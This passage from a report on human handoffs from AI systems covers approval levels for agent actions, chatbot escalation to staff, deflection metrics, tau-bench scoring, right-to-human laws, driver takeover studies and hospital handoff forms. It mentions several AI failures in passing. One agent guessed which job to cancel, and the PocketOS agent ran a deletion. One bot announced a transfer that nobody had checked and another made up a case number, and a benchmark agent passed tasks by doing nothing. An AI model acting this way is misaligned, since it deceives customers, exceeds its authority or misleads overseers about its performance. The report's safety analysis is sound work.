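| Only the agent's own workspace | No prompt; review the finished work | Save a copy first, or ask |
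| Colleagues or shared systems | Automatic check; ask if it flags the action | A person approves the exact action |
| Customers, the public or outside services | A person approves the plan | A person approves the exact action |

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who follows a similar rule. He uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to approving each action himself. A bad comment is easy to delete, but the colleague may already have read it.

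"In time" means before the harm occurs. A company may be able to restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't undo the outage its customers had in the meantime. If nobody has ever tested the backup, it is safer to treat the deletion as irreversible. Sending a confidential file to an outside website is also permanent, even though it destroys nothing.

How far an action reaches depends on what the agent's access allows as well as on what the user intends. An access token the agent finds by chance may cover far more than the current task, so using it should always require approval. The agent should also ask when it has inferred the target of an action. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

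This scheme should produce few enough prompts for people to read them. In its study of agent use, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of about a million actions were irreversible. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 500 actions a day would see about four prompts for irreversible actions, plus some for actions that affect outsiders. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, and the rate will vary between workplaces, so a team should count its prompts. If people are approving dozens a day, making more of the actions reversible is better than asking people to concentrate harder.

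Approval also has to be required on every route to the action, which it wasn't at PocketOS. In a safer setup, the access token would not have allowed deletions, and the system that holds the database would have issued a separate token, valid for that deletion alone, after a person had approved it.

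## Letting customers reach a member of staff

A developer can interrupt a coding agent at any moment, but a customer who wants to reach a person has to ask the company's software, which also controls whether the request gets through. The company saves money each time a request doesn't get through, so it can easily mistake a missed escalation for a success.

### What has to happen before the bot promises a transfer

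Suppose a hotel has charged a customer twice for a room, and at 5:50 p.m. she types that she wants to talk to someone. The handoff then has five steps.

1. Trigger: the software recognises the request. It should accept ordinary phrases such as "agent" or "real person", without making her answer three more questions first.
2. Routing: the software picks a team that can refund money. A person who can only read out the same help article is no improvement on the bot.
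3. Availability check: the software finds out whether someone on that team is signed in and has room for another case. Published opening hours aren't enough, because at ten to six everyone may be busy or on the way home.
4. Transfer: the case goes to that person with the conversation attached, so that she needn't repeat her story, and the bot stops replying.
5. Confirmation: the person accepts the case, and the customer learns that someone has it. If nobody accepts within a couple of minutes, the software offers her a call-back.

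The typical failure is a bot that announces a transfer before the software has checked whether anyone is free. A language model can easily write that it is connecting the customer to a colleague, because such a sentence often follows a request for a person. If nobody is free, the customer is left watching a silent chat window. The Facebook chatbot that made up a case number was an extreme version of this. The fix is to have the bot state only what the software has established.

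| What the software has established | What the bot may tell the customer |
|---|---|
| She has asked for a person | It is checking whether someone is free |
| Nobody is free | When someone can call her, with a choice of times |
| The ticket system has returned a number | Her case is in the queue, under that number |
| A member of staff has accepted the case | Who has it |

A failed handoff may also be counted as a success. In the discussion under *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, by the customer-service software company Zendesk, a client describes a ticket for which the software had suggested help articles. A member of staff answered it on Monday morning, more than 72 hours later, but the software had already tagged it as an automated resolution because nobody had added a public comment in the meantime. In the client's first test, on about 100 real tickets, around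 30% had not in fact been resolved automatically. Another client in the discussion found conversations counted as resolved when the user had simply left.

These complaints come from individual clients, and Zendesk has since changed its reporting. A language model now reads each conversation to judge whether the customer got a satisfactory answer, and those that fail don't count as automated resolutions. The count affects clients' bills as well as their statistics, because Zendesk allots each client a number of automated resolutions and sells extra ones. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* says that, from May 2026, dashboards separate "contained" resolutions from "verified" ones, which need further signs that the outcome was complete and satisfactory.

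Zendesk counts a conversation as an "automated resolution" if the AI agent identified a request and gave a response, and as an "assisted escalation" if the agent escalated it to a person. Neither definition requires that a person ever replied. A model that reads only the conversation also can't verify that a refund reached the customer's card.

### Why a rising deflection rate can be bad news

The deflection rate includes customers who give up, so a company can raise it without solving more problems. Suppose a company gets 1,000 contacts a week and its bot can solve half of them. Each contact that reaches staff costs $8, and staff solve 90% of the problems they receive. The company then moves the button for reaching a person to a place where few customers find it.

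| | Button easy to find | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the bot | 500 | 500 |
| Customer gives up | 100 | 250 |
| Reaches staff | 400 | 250 |
| Deflection rate | 60% | 75% |
| Problems solved in total | 860 | 725 |
| Cost of staff time | $3,200 | $2,000 |

The deflection rate has risen by 15 percentage points, although the bot is no better than before. The company saves $1,200 but leaves 135 more problems unsolved, a saving of about $9 per additional unsolved problem. If one in ten of those customers leaves, the losses cancel out the saving once each lost customer is worth about $90.

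Repeat contact within 72 hours is a better measure. If 60% of the customers who give up try again in that time, and nobody else does, hiding the button raises the repeat rate among deflected contacts from 10% (60 of 600) to 20% (150 of 750), even though the deflection rate improves.

The repeat rate also misses some unresolved problems. A customer who chats on Monday and phones on Tuesday counts as a repeat only if the company links the two records. Someone who leaves for a competitor isn't counted at all. Billing questions need a longer window, because someone promised a refund on the next bill won't discover that it's missing for a month. The most awkward case is the customer who believes a transfer is under way and sends no new message while she waits, so she appears satisfied.

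A company can count the requests for a person and check how many led to a reply from a member of staff within the promised time. It can also check outcomes in its own records, such as whether a promised refund was paid.

### How tau-bench scores a transfer

Before launch, many builders compare models on tau-bench, a family of tests that the customer-service company Sierra began publishing in 2024. One model plays a support agent for a shop or an airline, and a second plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking things up and changing orders or bookings. Another tool transfers the customer to a human. Under the policy, the agent can use it only for requests it can't handle with its other tools.

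The original tau-bench scores an agent mainly by comparing the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. A transfer doesn't change the database, so an agent that needlessly transfers a customer who was entitled to an exchange fails the task. But if the correct result is no change, because the policy forbids the refund the customer wants, the agent can pass by refusing, transferring the customer or doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper on flawed agent benchmarks that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

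The later tau²-bench can also check for particular actions. Under its policies, the agent must call the transfer tool before informing the customer, which is the right order. But the transfer always works in both versions, so a high score doesn't show what happens when nobody is free. A company's own tests should include cases that must go to a person and cases that must not, scored separately, and some in which the transfer tool reports that everyone is busy.

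### What companies reported, and what they reversed

Published results from real deployments come almost entirely from the companies themselves. In February 2025, the software company Salesforce reported that its AI agent had handled 380,000 conversations on its help site, resolving 84% and passing 2% to a person. The other 14% were neither resolved nor escalated, which is about seven conversations for each one passed to a person. Some of those customers may have found the answer on another page. The figures also leave out customers who didn't use the agent, and a customer with a serious fault may well have phoned instead.

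Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. This was two thirds of its customer-service chats and, by Klarna's account, the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, which is stronger evidence of the assistant's performance than the volume, but it didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to check the figure. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much weight on cost had led to lower quality. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting staff again so that customers could always reach a person.

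In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, conceding that it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors. The bot may have handled those 2,000 calls while total demand grew. A bank deciding how many staff to keep needs to know how many calls are left for them, which it can't work out from the number of calls the bot handles alone.

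### When customers accept a bot

Experiments suggest that customers dislike having to go through a bot to reach staff, even when it would save them time. Kagan, Hathaway and Dada, in *AI Chatbots in Customer Service*, gave participants a choice between waiting for a person and trying a chatbot that might fail and pass them on. Participants chose the chatbot more often when it performed better, but still less often than they would have to minimise their expected time. Much of the reluctance came from a dislike of the two-stage process itself, which the researchers call gatekeeper aversion, and distrust of algorithms could add to it. More people chose the chatbot when they knew its average waiting time and what it could and couldn't do.

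Customers also care why the company is using a bot. Castelo and colleagues (2023) found that people rated identical service lower when a bot provided it, because they assumed the company was cutting costs at their expense. They rated the bot's service no lower when the company shared the savings through lower prices, and rated it higher when the bot was clearly better than a person.

The two sets of experiments support a fairly cheap design in which the bot tells customers at the start what it can settle, how long that usually takes and how to reach a person, though neither set measured how people react when a promised transfer fails. Hiding the option to reach a person probably makes people more suspicious of the bot. But companies have a commercial reason to be less open. In a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, Luo and colleagues (2019) found that purchases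 fell by almost 80% when a chatbot disclosed before a sales call that it was a bot. The company was calling to sell loans, so the effect on people seeking help may be quite different.

### Rights to reach a person

Lawmakers have started to require both disclosure and a way to reach a member of staff. The strictest of these laws is Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025). California passed a weaker law, *AB 1609* (CalMatters, 2026), in September 2026. New York City proposed a rule that October, and a New York State Senate bill would go further for phone calls.

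| | Who must comply | How soon a customer must reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Basic services such as water, energy and transport, and larger companies in general | Under three minutes for 95% of requests, "on average" |
| California | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| New York City (proposed) | Businesses that use automated customer service | Quickly, if the chatbot can't fulfil the request |
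| New York State (bill) | Businesses with at least 100 employees and over $50 million in revenue | Five minutes from the start of a call |

Spanish law bars companies from relying on automated answering alone and lets customers ask for a person at any point in a conversation with a bot. A customer who is unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the same call or, if that isn't possible within three minutes, get back to them the same working day. The company can't cut a customer off because of a long wait, and it must issue a reference that lets the customer follow a complaint. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and the law firm Monlex calculates that companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply.

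The words "on average" leave the three-minute limit unclear. Read strictly, the limit requires 95 of every 100 requests to reach a person within three minutes. A looser reading requires only that the quickest 95 have an average wait below three minutes. If 60 of those 95 people waited one minute and the other 35 waited six, the company would meet the looser standard but miss the strict one, because only 60 of the 100 requests reached a person in time. A builder should plan for the strict reading, because the company bears the burden of proving that it complied and has to pay for an annual audit of its figures. For the same reasons, the company needs to record when each customer asked for a person and when one answered.

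California's law requires only a "good faith effort", which a business can satisfy with commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance. After the first connection, the business must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Hospitals are exempt for communications about care and billing. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

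The law would also not have covered Daniel Fisk Bennett, the Facebook user who unsuccessfully asked for a human. It protects only California residents, and he lives in Washington State. It also excludes free services that offer a paid upgrade, which probably covers most use of social networks.

New York City's proposal focuses more on the quality of the automated help. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that businesses would have to disclose the automation, offer a person as an alternative, provide automated help in a "reasonable and timely manner", and avoid sending people round menus that don't answer their question or giving them irrelevant or incorrect information. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that failing to disclose the automation clearly at the start would be a deceptive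 trade practice. Gold (2026) writes in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* that a business would have to connect the customer to a person quickly when the chatbot can't fulfil the request. The chatbot's failure would therefore trigger the duty to hand off, whereas California's deadline runs only from the customer's request.

American customers have no general right to reach a person. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in 2025, would require companies to disclose AI use on calls and to transfer customers on request to a person in the United States. The consumer advocate Elliott (August 2026) complained in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* that states were acting while the federal government left some consumers stuck in chat loops.

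European Union law has a broader but vaguer standard. A German consumer federation sued Amazon for not giving shoppers its phone number clearly enough before they bought. The EU's highest court ruled that a seller need not open a phone line but must offer a quick and efficient means of contact, which can be instant messaging or a call-back (Court of Justice of the European Union, *An e-commerce platform such as Amazon is not obliged in all cases*, 2019). National courts decide whether the seller's method is good enough. The case was about contact details, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot with no person behind it would pass, though one that kept sending customers back to the same answers would be hard to defend as efficient.

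In July 2026, Irish outlets reported a new EU right to ask for a person instead of a chatbot, for example in Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*. They were probably referring to a 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance, whose rules apply from June 2026. It entitles customers to human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. If so, the right covers only financial services and wouldn't help a customer with a late parcel, for example.

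### The argument over a general right

Business groups opposed an early version of California's bill that allowed five minutes for a customer to reach a person. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the state's chamber of commerce and ten other groups, argues that such limits would push staff to rush. In its example, a caller claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. Staff have to verify the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, and hurrying them would help fraudsters. The letter also warns that companies would need hundreds more staff and pass the cost on to customers. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) also calls the limits too rigid, but accepts that customers can find it hard to reach a person.

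Legislators met many of these objections. They lengthened the deadline to 15 minutes, allowed appointments, dropped the requirement to offer a phone line and excused failures caused by events outside the company's control. The final text is stricter in one respect, because prosecutors no longer have to show a "pattern or practice" of violations. The executor's total wait could still exceed the one-hour limit, but a company can avoid most of that wait by ending the call and booking another once it has checked the documents.

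Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer protection commissioner, told reporters that companies had hidden behind technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI would make this worse. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, endless automated replies do the most harm in urgent or sensitive matters, such as disputed debts and healthcare. The bill's sponsor was a union, the Communications Workers of America, and an analysis for the California Legislature records unions' concern that chatbots could displace workers. The union has an interest in increasing the number of call-centre jobs, and the chamber's members have an interest in reducing it.

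The cost of such a right depends on how many customers use it. A company whose bot solves most problems should get few requests for a person, so the cost falls mostly on companies whose bots do badly. This answers much of the objection about cost, but the experiments on gatekeeper aversion suggest that some customers will ask for a person even when the bot would have been quicker, and the company has to pay for those calls too.

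A deadline that starts with the customer's request also doesn't help people who don't know they need to ask. A quick connection helps little if the person who answers has no authority to fix the problem. California's definition of a customer service agent requires a human being who provides service or support, but doesn't require that person to be able to approve a refund. Spain's right to a supervisor comes closer to giving customers someone with that authority, and a company can go further by routing disputed charges straight to staff who can return the money.

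## Allowing enough time: what studies of drivers found

California's law gives a company 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person, but that person still has to understand the case before they can help. Researchers have timed this part of a handoff most closely in simulated Level 3 cars, where the driver may be reading or playing a game when the takeover request sounds. The studies show that people often take control before they have checked what is going on, and that the slowest people take several times as long as the average. They don't show how many minutes a nurse or a support agent needs.

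### From the warning to steady driving

A driver who takes over has to notice the request, look up, put their hands on the wheel, work out what is happening, choose what to do and steady the car. These stages overlap. For example, a driver may brake before deciding where to steer.

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017) timed most of the stages in a simulator with 60 drivers aged 20 to 76. One group played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The table shows how long it took 90% of that group to reach each point after the request.

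| What the driver had done | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 |

Many of these drivers were therefore in control of the car before they had checked its speed or what was beside it. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 170 metres in five seconds. The automation doesn't account for the whole delay, because these drivers' glances came at most five seconds later than those of people who had been driving all along. A mirror glance also only suggests that a driver is gathering information, and it may come before or after they understand the situation.

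Touching the wheel is an even weaker sign, because drivers can do it by reflex without knowing anything about the traffic. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision. They had taken over by the usual definition, because researchers normally measure takeover time up to the first deliberate steering or braking.

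Drivers take even longer to steady the car. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 experienced drivers in a simulator. The car's automation switched off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. The drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then a burst of them, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Eriksson notes in the thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017) that these drivers got no advance request to take over, which may have lengthened the delay.

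Merat and colleagues found that drivers coped better when the automation switched off at regular intervals. But the irregular switch-offs happened only when drivers were already looking away, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of predictability from the harm of distraction.

### Five seconds, seven seconds or no hurry

In *“Take over!”*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested how drivers use a little extra time. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator and distracted them with a task on a screen. The car ahead then swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the takeover request sounded either five or seven seconds before the driver's car would have hit it.

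According to Liang and colleagues' review, the drivers first braked or steered after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds, and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. The group with seven seconds therefore took about 0.8 seconds longer to act, but still had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre (4.1 seconds rather than 2.9).

Drivers given five seconds' warning reacted faster but less well. Three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so a car in the blind spot could have caused an accident.

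Gold and colleagues also had a small group drive the same route by hand. The manual drivers given five seconds' notice had less time left for the manoeuvre than the automated group given seven, yet they braked and swerved about half as hard. This manual group had only five drivers, but the difference suggests that knowing the traffic beforehand helps more than an extra second or two to act.

People respond faster when they have less time, but only up to a point. Eriksson's thesis describes an experiment by Payre and colleagues in which drivers given 30 seconds' notice took an average of 8.7 seconds to take back control the first time and 6.8 the second. With only 2 seconds' notice they took 4.3 seconds on average, more than two seconds too long.

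In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over on a simulated motorway with no hazard ahead and no time pressure. Some of the requests came while the drivers were reading a newspaper. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. Their times were longer on average, and varied more, when they had been reading. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers suggest that designers focus on the range of times instead of the average.

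A driver who took 25 seconds to take back control with nothing at stake might have done it in five if a crash had been ahead. Unhurried times therefore overstate the minimum a person needs, but emergency times are shorter than a person needs to do the job well. For an escalation path, relying on emergency times is the more dangerous mistake, because a rushed decision looks like a success in the timing data.

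A longer warning can improve how people drive after they take over. Pampel, Large and colleagues, in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, gave 16 drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' notice and didn't let them take over early. In the minute after taking over, drivers controlled their speed better and were more aware of their surroundings when they had been given the longer warning. The sample is small, but the researchers fixed the warning time, whereas drivers in most unhurried tests chose when to take over.

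### What the average hides

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. They also calculated how much the average changed when a study directly compared two conditions.

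| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a tablet | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Request by sound or vibration, not only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

The last figure comes from five or fewer studies. In less urgent situations, drivers use the extra time to check mirrors or adjust their seat, so the first figure doesn't mean that extra time impairs them. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast people can take over and how fast they see a reason to. This distinction may also explain why the researchers found no consistent effect of age.

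Many published times are too short for a first emergency because drivers get faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so they had often taken over before, whereas a driver on the road may go months without a request to take over.

The average and the spread rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. A fixed safety margin is therefore unlikely to suit both easy and hard situations, because whatever slows the average person usually slows the slowest people by more. There are large exceptions. Eriksson's thesis lists an experiment by Belderbos in which drivers had ten seconds. Two conditions had almost identical averages, 5.86 and 5.87 seconds, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.57 seconds in the first and 4.01 in the second. If the times followed a lognormal curve, the lopsided shape typical of reaction times, about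 1.5% of drivers would miss the limit in the first condition and 12% in the second.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. Accidents come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages give little information about those. The reported averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and real takeovers may differ. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers and calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. These were probably test drivers who were watching the road, so their times don't show how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

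### How much time researchers recommend

Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments whose recommended time budgets run from 5 to 15 seconds. For the ten that also reported takeover times, they subtracted those times from the budgets. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over, which left 6.00 seconds of the recommended budget. By this estimate, drivers need more than twice as long after taking control as before it.

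These recommendations depend heavily on which time budgets the researchers tested. In 8 of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. An experiment that compares four seconds with seven can show that seven is better but not that it is enough, so drivers may well need more than six seconds on top of the takeover time.

More time probably stops helping at some point. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results improve as drivers get more time, peak and then slowly decline, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They suggest experiments to measure this curve. They also recommend that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer, instead of giving everyone the same amount of warning. The buffer has to be large enough to cover errors in the prediction.

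### What the rules require when nobody responds

The international rules for Level 3 cars don't rely on every driver being quick enough. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways and similar roads, requires this sequence:

1. The car issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. If it knows in advance where it will have to stop driving itself, such as at the end of a motorway, it must ask early enough to be able to halt before that point.
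2. The car keeps driving while it waits, and strengthens the warning within four seconds if the driver hasn't responded.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It must allow at least ten seconds from the demand before it does so, then slows to a stop with its hazard lights on.

After a severe fault, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. It must respond to an imminent collision itself and keep checking that the driver is in the seat and able to respond. A chatbot follows the same principle when it checks whether a member of staff is free before promising a transfer.

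Ten seconds is thus the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to take over, rather than a finding that ten seconds is enough. The simulated car in Kuehn and colleagues' experiment also stopped itself if the driver hadn't taken over after ten seconds, which happened in some cases. A stationary car on a motorway is still a hazard, but a much smaller one than a moving car that nobody controls.

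At 120 km/h, the whole sequence takes about 470 metres. The car travels 333 metres in ten seconds and another 139 while braking at 4 metres per second squared, the limit the regulation normally sets for this manoeuvre. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres. A Level 3 system is much easier to build if it only operates at low speed, but it is also less useful to the buyer.

### Why two carmakers gave up Level 3

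In February 2026, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* cited a German trade paper's report that BMW would drop its Level 3 system from the 7 Series in April. The system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes had already shelved its own system, which worked at up to 95 km/h. The reported reasons were that the technology was expensive and drivers could use it in few situations.

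None of these reasons concerns drivers who failed to take over, so the withdrawals don't prove that people can or can't handle takeover requests. The carmakers had managed the handover problem by keeping to easy roads and low speeds and by building cars that could stop themselves. They had not found a way to make a distracted person ready within seconds.

Both companies now offer Level 2 systems, in which the driver must watch the road throughout. BMW's works at up to 130 km/h. Drivers no longer have to take over in the middle of a film or a game, but they have to notice trouble themselves, sometimes with no warning. In Kuehn and colleagues' experiment, even drivers who only monitored the automation reacted later than those who drove by hand.

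Carmakers are still pursuing Level 3. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two models for use on set roads, a Changan limited to 50 km/h in traffic jams and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h. Fleet operators were to run them at first. General Motors has announced a system for 2028 that will let drivers look away from the road. Like the German systems, the Chinese models are approved only for narrow conditions, which give the car more time to handle the situation if the driver does not respond.

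### How far the comparison with office work goes

These experiments involved no nurses, support agents or developers, so applying them to office work is an analogy. The analogy is strongest for the gap between responding and understanding. A support agent can click "accept" and type a greeting within seconds, before understanding the problem, just as a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic. Time to first reply measures only the response. A better measure is the time until the person makes a decision that nobody later has to reverse, or can correctly say what the customer needs and what the system has already tried.

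Operators' takeover times should also vary widely, probably more than drivers' do. Drivers in an experiment all face much the same few scenes, while escalated cases can range from a double charge to a dispute over a dead relative's account.

Absorbing side tasks also slow people's responses in both settings, but the driving figures may be misleading for operators. Holding a device slowed drivers far more than a hands-free visual task did, and part of that delay was the time it takes to put something down and move an arm. An operator already at a keyboard doesn't have that delay, but may have to save a half-finished case and remember where they were, which could take longer than putting down a tablet. The difference between a sound and a silent visual signal is easier to apply to operators, because someone busy with one case may not notice an urgent one that appears only as a new line in a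 queue.

The times found for drivers, such as ten seconds, don't carry over to a call centre, even when multiplied by some factor. At 240 words a minute, a 3,000-word transcript takes more than 12 minutes to read, and the operator may then need to check an account or run a test.

A driver also starts with a large advantage over an operator receiving a case. Drivers chose the destination, know the car and saw the road a few minutes ago, so they are returning to a task they recently left. A receiving operator has usually never followed the case and has to learn it from the start. Operators who rarely do such work may also be out of practice. An office may first have to find someone who is free, whereas a driver is always in the seat.

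Office work has an advantage over driving because many cases can wait. A customer's refund request is the same an hour later, and a coding agent can leave its files untouched until a developer has read them. Some actions, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, leave no time for a person to step in once they begin, so the system has to wait for the person before starting them.

### Budgeting for the slow tail

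A team should time its own handoffs, from the alert to a sound decision, and set the time budget by the slowest cases it can't afford to lose. Suppose half of a company's handoffs take less than 4 minutes and the average is 6. If the times follow a lognormal curve, these are the results of different budgets:

| Time budget | Handoffs that come too late |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes (the average) | 33% |
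| 13 minutes | 10% |
| 18 minutes | 5% |
| 33 minutes | 1% |

If the company allows only the average response time, one case in three will be answered late. Reducing late answers from 10% to 1% means allowing another 20 minutes, and many cases can't wait that much longer. The company also needs to record unanswered cases and count them as late. If it leaves them out, as the driving studies often did, its figures will look best when its staff are most overloaded.

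When the slowest responses take longer than the time available, the team can escalate sooner, help people understand cases faster or make waiting less harmful. If the team escalates sooner, the system has less information at that point and will send more cases it could have settled itself. If staff then learn to treat early requests as false alarms, they may respond more slowly to all of them.

The share of handoffs that a time budget should cover depends on what happens when help is late. Covering 95% may be enough if the system does something safe when time runs out, as the car does when it stops. If a late answer would cause serious harm, even 99% may be too low, and a small trial can't establish a higher figure. After 300 handoffs with none late, the true rate of late answers could still be about 1%. Even with good timing data, a team facing that risk can't rely on the speed of its staff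 and needs a system that stays safe when nobody answers.

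## Passing on what the person needs to know

Shortening a case can help an operator decide sooner, but it may also remove the part that matters. Five things often go missing. The first is the goal, as when a customer who complains at length about a late parcel wants to cancel the order. The second is what the system has already tried, without which the operator may suggest the same fix again. The third is any promise made to the customer, because "you'll hear from us today" reads like politeness in a transcript, although the customer will expect the company to keep its word. The fourth is uncertainty, which is lost when the summary presents an early guess as fact. The fifth is the reason for the escalation, which may never have been put into words because a fixed rule or a low confidence score triggered it.

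Companies may not notice how often customers have to repeat themselves. TechTargetジャパン's *「また同じ説明か」* (2026) reports a survey by Twilio in which 54% of 351 Japanese consumers had had to repeat information they had already given a chatbot, while 83% of 34 Japanese business leaders said their chatbot could look up past exchanges. Twilio sells customer-contact software, so it has an interest in the findings, and the consumers weren't necessarily customers of those leaders' companies. But both answers could be true of the same company, because a system can store a conversation without using it.

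### Transcript, summary or form

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had a second model finish the work. The second model always received the half-edited files, either alone or with the full log, a free-form summary or a structured form. The table shows roughly how much text each format added and how long a person would need to read it at 240 words a minute.

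| Format | Characters | Reading time | What the reader may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 80,000 | 55 minutes | Useful evidence buried among dead ends |
| Free-form summary | 2,600 | 2 minutes | Details the writer left out, such as an exact test command |
| Structured form | 2,800 | 2 minutes | Anything that doesn't fit a field |

All three formats reduced the median number of steps the second model took, the log by 57% to 59% and the two kinds of note by 20% to 46%. The effect on the share of tasks solved was smaller, and for two of the three models the gain from notes could have been due to chance.

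The better kind of note varied by task. On one task, only the model given the structured form succeeded. That form listed the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about the unfinished repair. On another task, the form left it unclear whether the earlier tests had passed. The model given that form failed, while the models given the log or the summary succeeded.

The log probably doesn't have the same advantage for people, because a model can read 80,000 characters in seconds and a person needs most of an hour. A short form serves a person better, with each entry linked to the relevant place in the transcript. The form also needs one free-text field for whatever its designers didn't foresee.

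### What hospitals have tested

Hospitals have the best evidence on structured handoffs, because doctors pass on their patients at every change of shift. The most studied form is I-PASS, named after its five elements. The last column below applies these elements to AI systems, which the hospital studies did not test.

| Element | On a hospital ward | In a case from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How urgent the case is |
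| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, and treatment so far | The person's goal, the facts and what the system tried |
| Action list | What the next doctor must do | The decision the operator must make |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | What is uncertain, and what to do if the first plan fails |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points back | The operator restates the case in their own words |

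In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals. They measured errors across 10,740 admissions, for six months before the change and six months after it, at the same time of year. Nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two physicians classified each one without knowing which period it came from.

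Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Handoffs took about as long as before, at roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

A before-and-after study can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Harm that nobody could have prevented, which a better handoff shouldn't affect, stayed about the same, and this supports I-PASS as the cause. But the nurses who searched for errors knew which period they were in. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handoffs improved at all nine. One hospital's error rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction would have been 17%.

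Later studies mostly confirm that I-PASS improves handoffs, but are less clear on whether it improves patient outcomes. Starmer, Spector and OToole (2023) extended the programme to 32 hospitals (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*). Reported harm linked to handoffs fell by nearly half (ACP Hospitalist, *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation*, 2022), although counting reports is a weaker method than searching every record. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found better handoffs 18 months later but no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions.

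A randomised trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina found the same rate of preventable harm with and without I-PASS, even though staff followed the format much more closely. The margin of error runs from a 26% reduction in harm to a 34% increase. Intensive care staff already check details closely, so they may have had less to gain.

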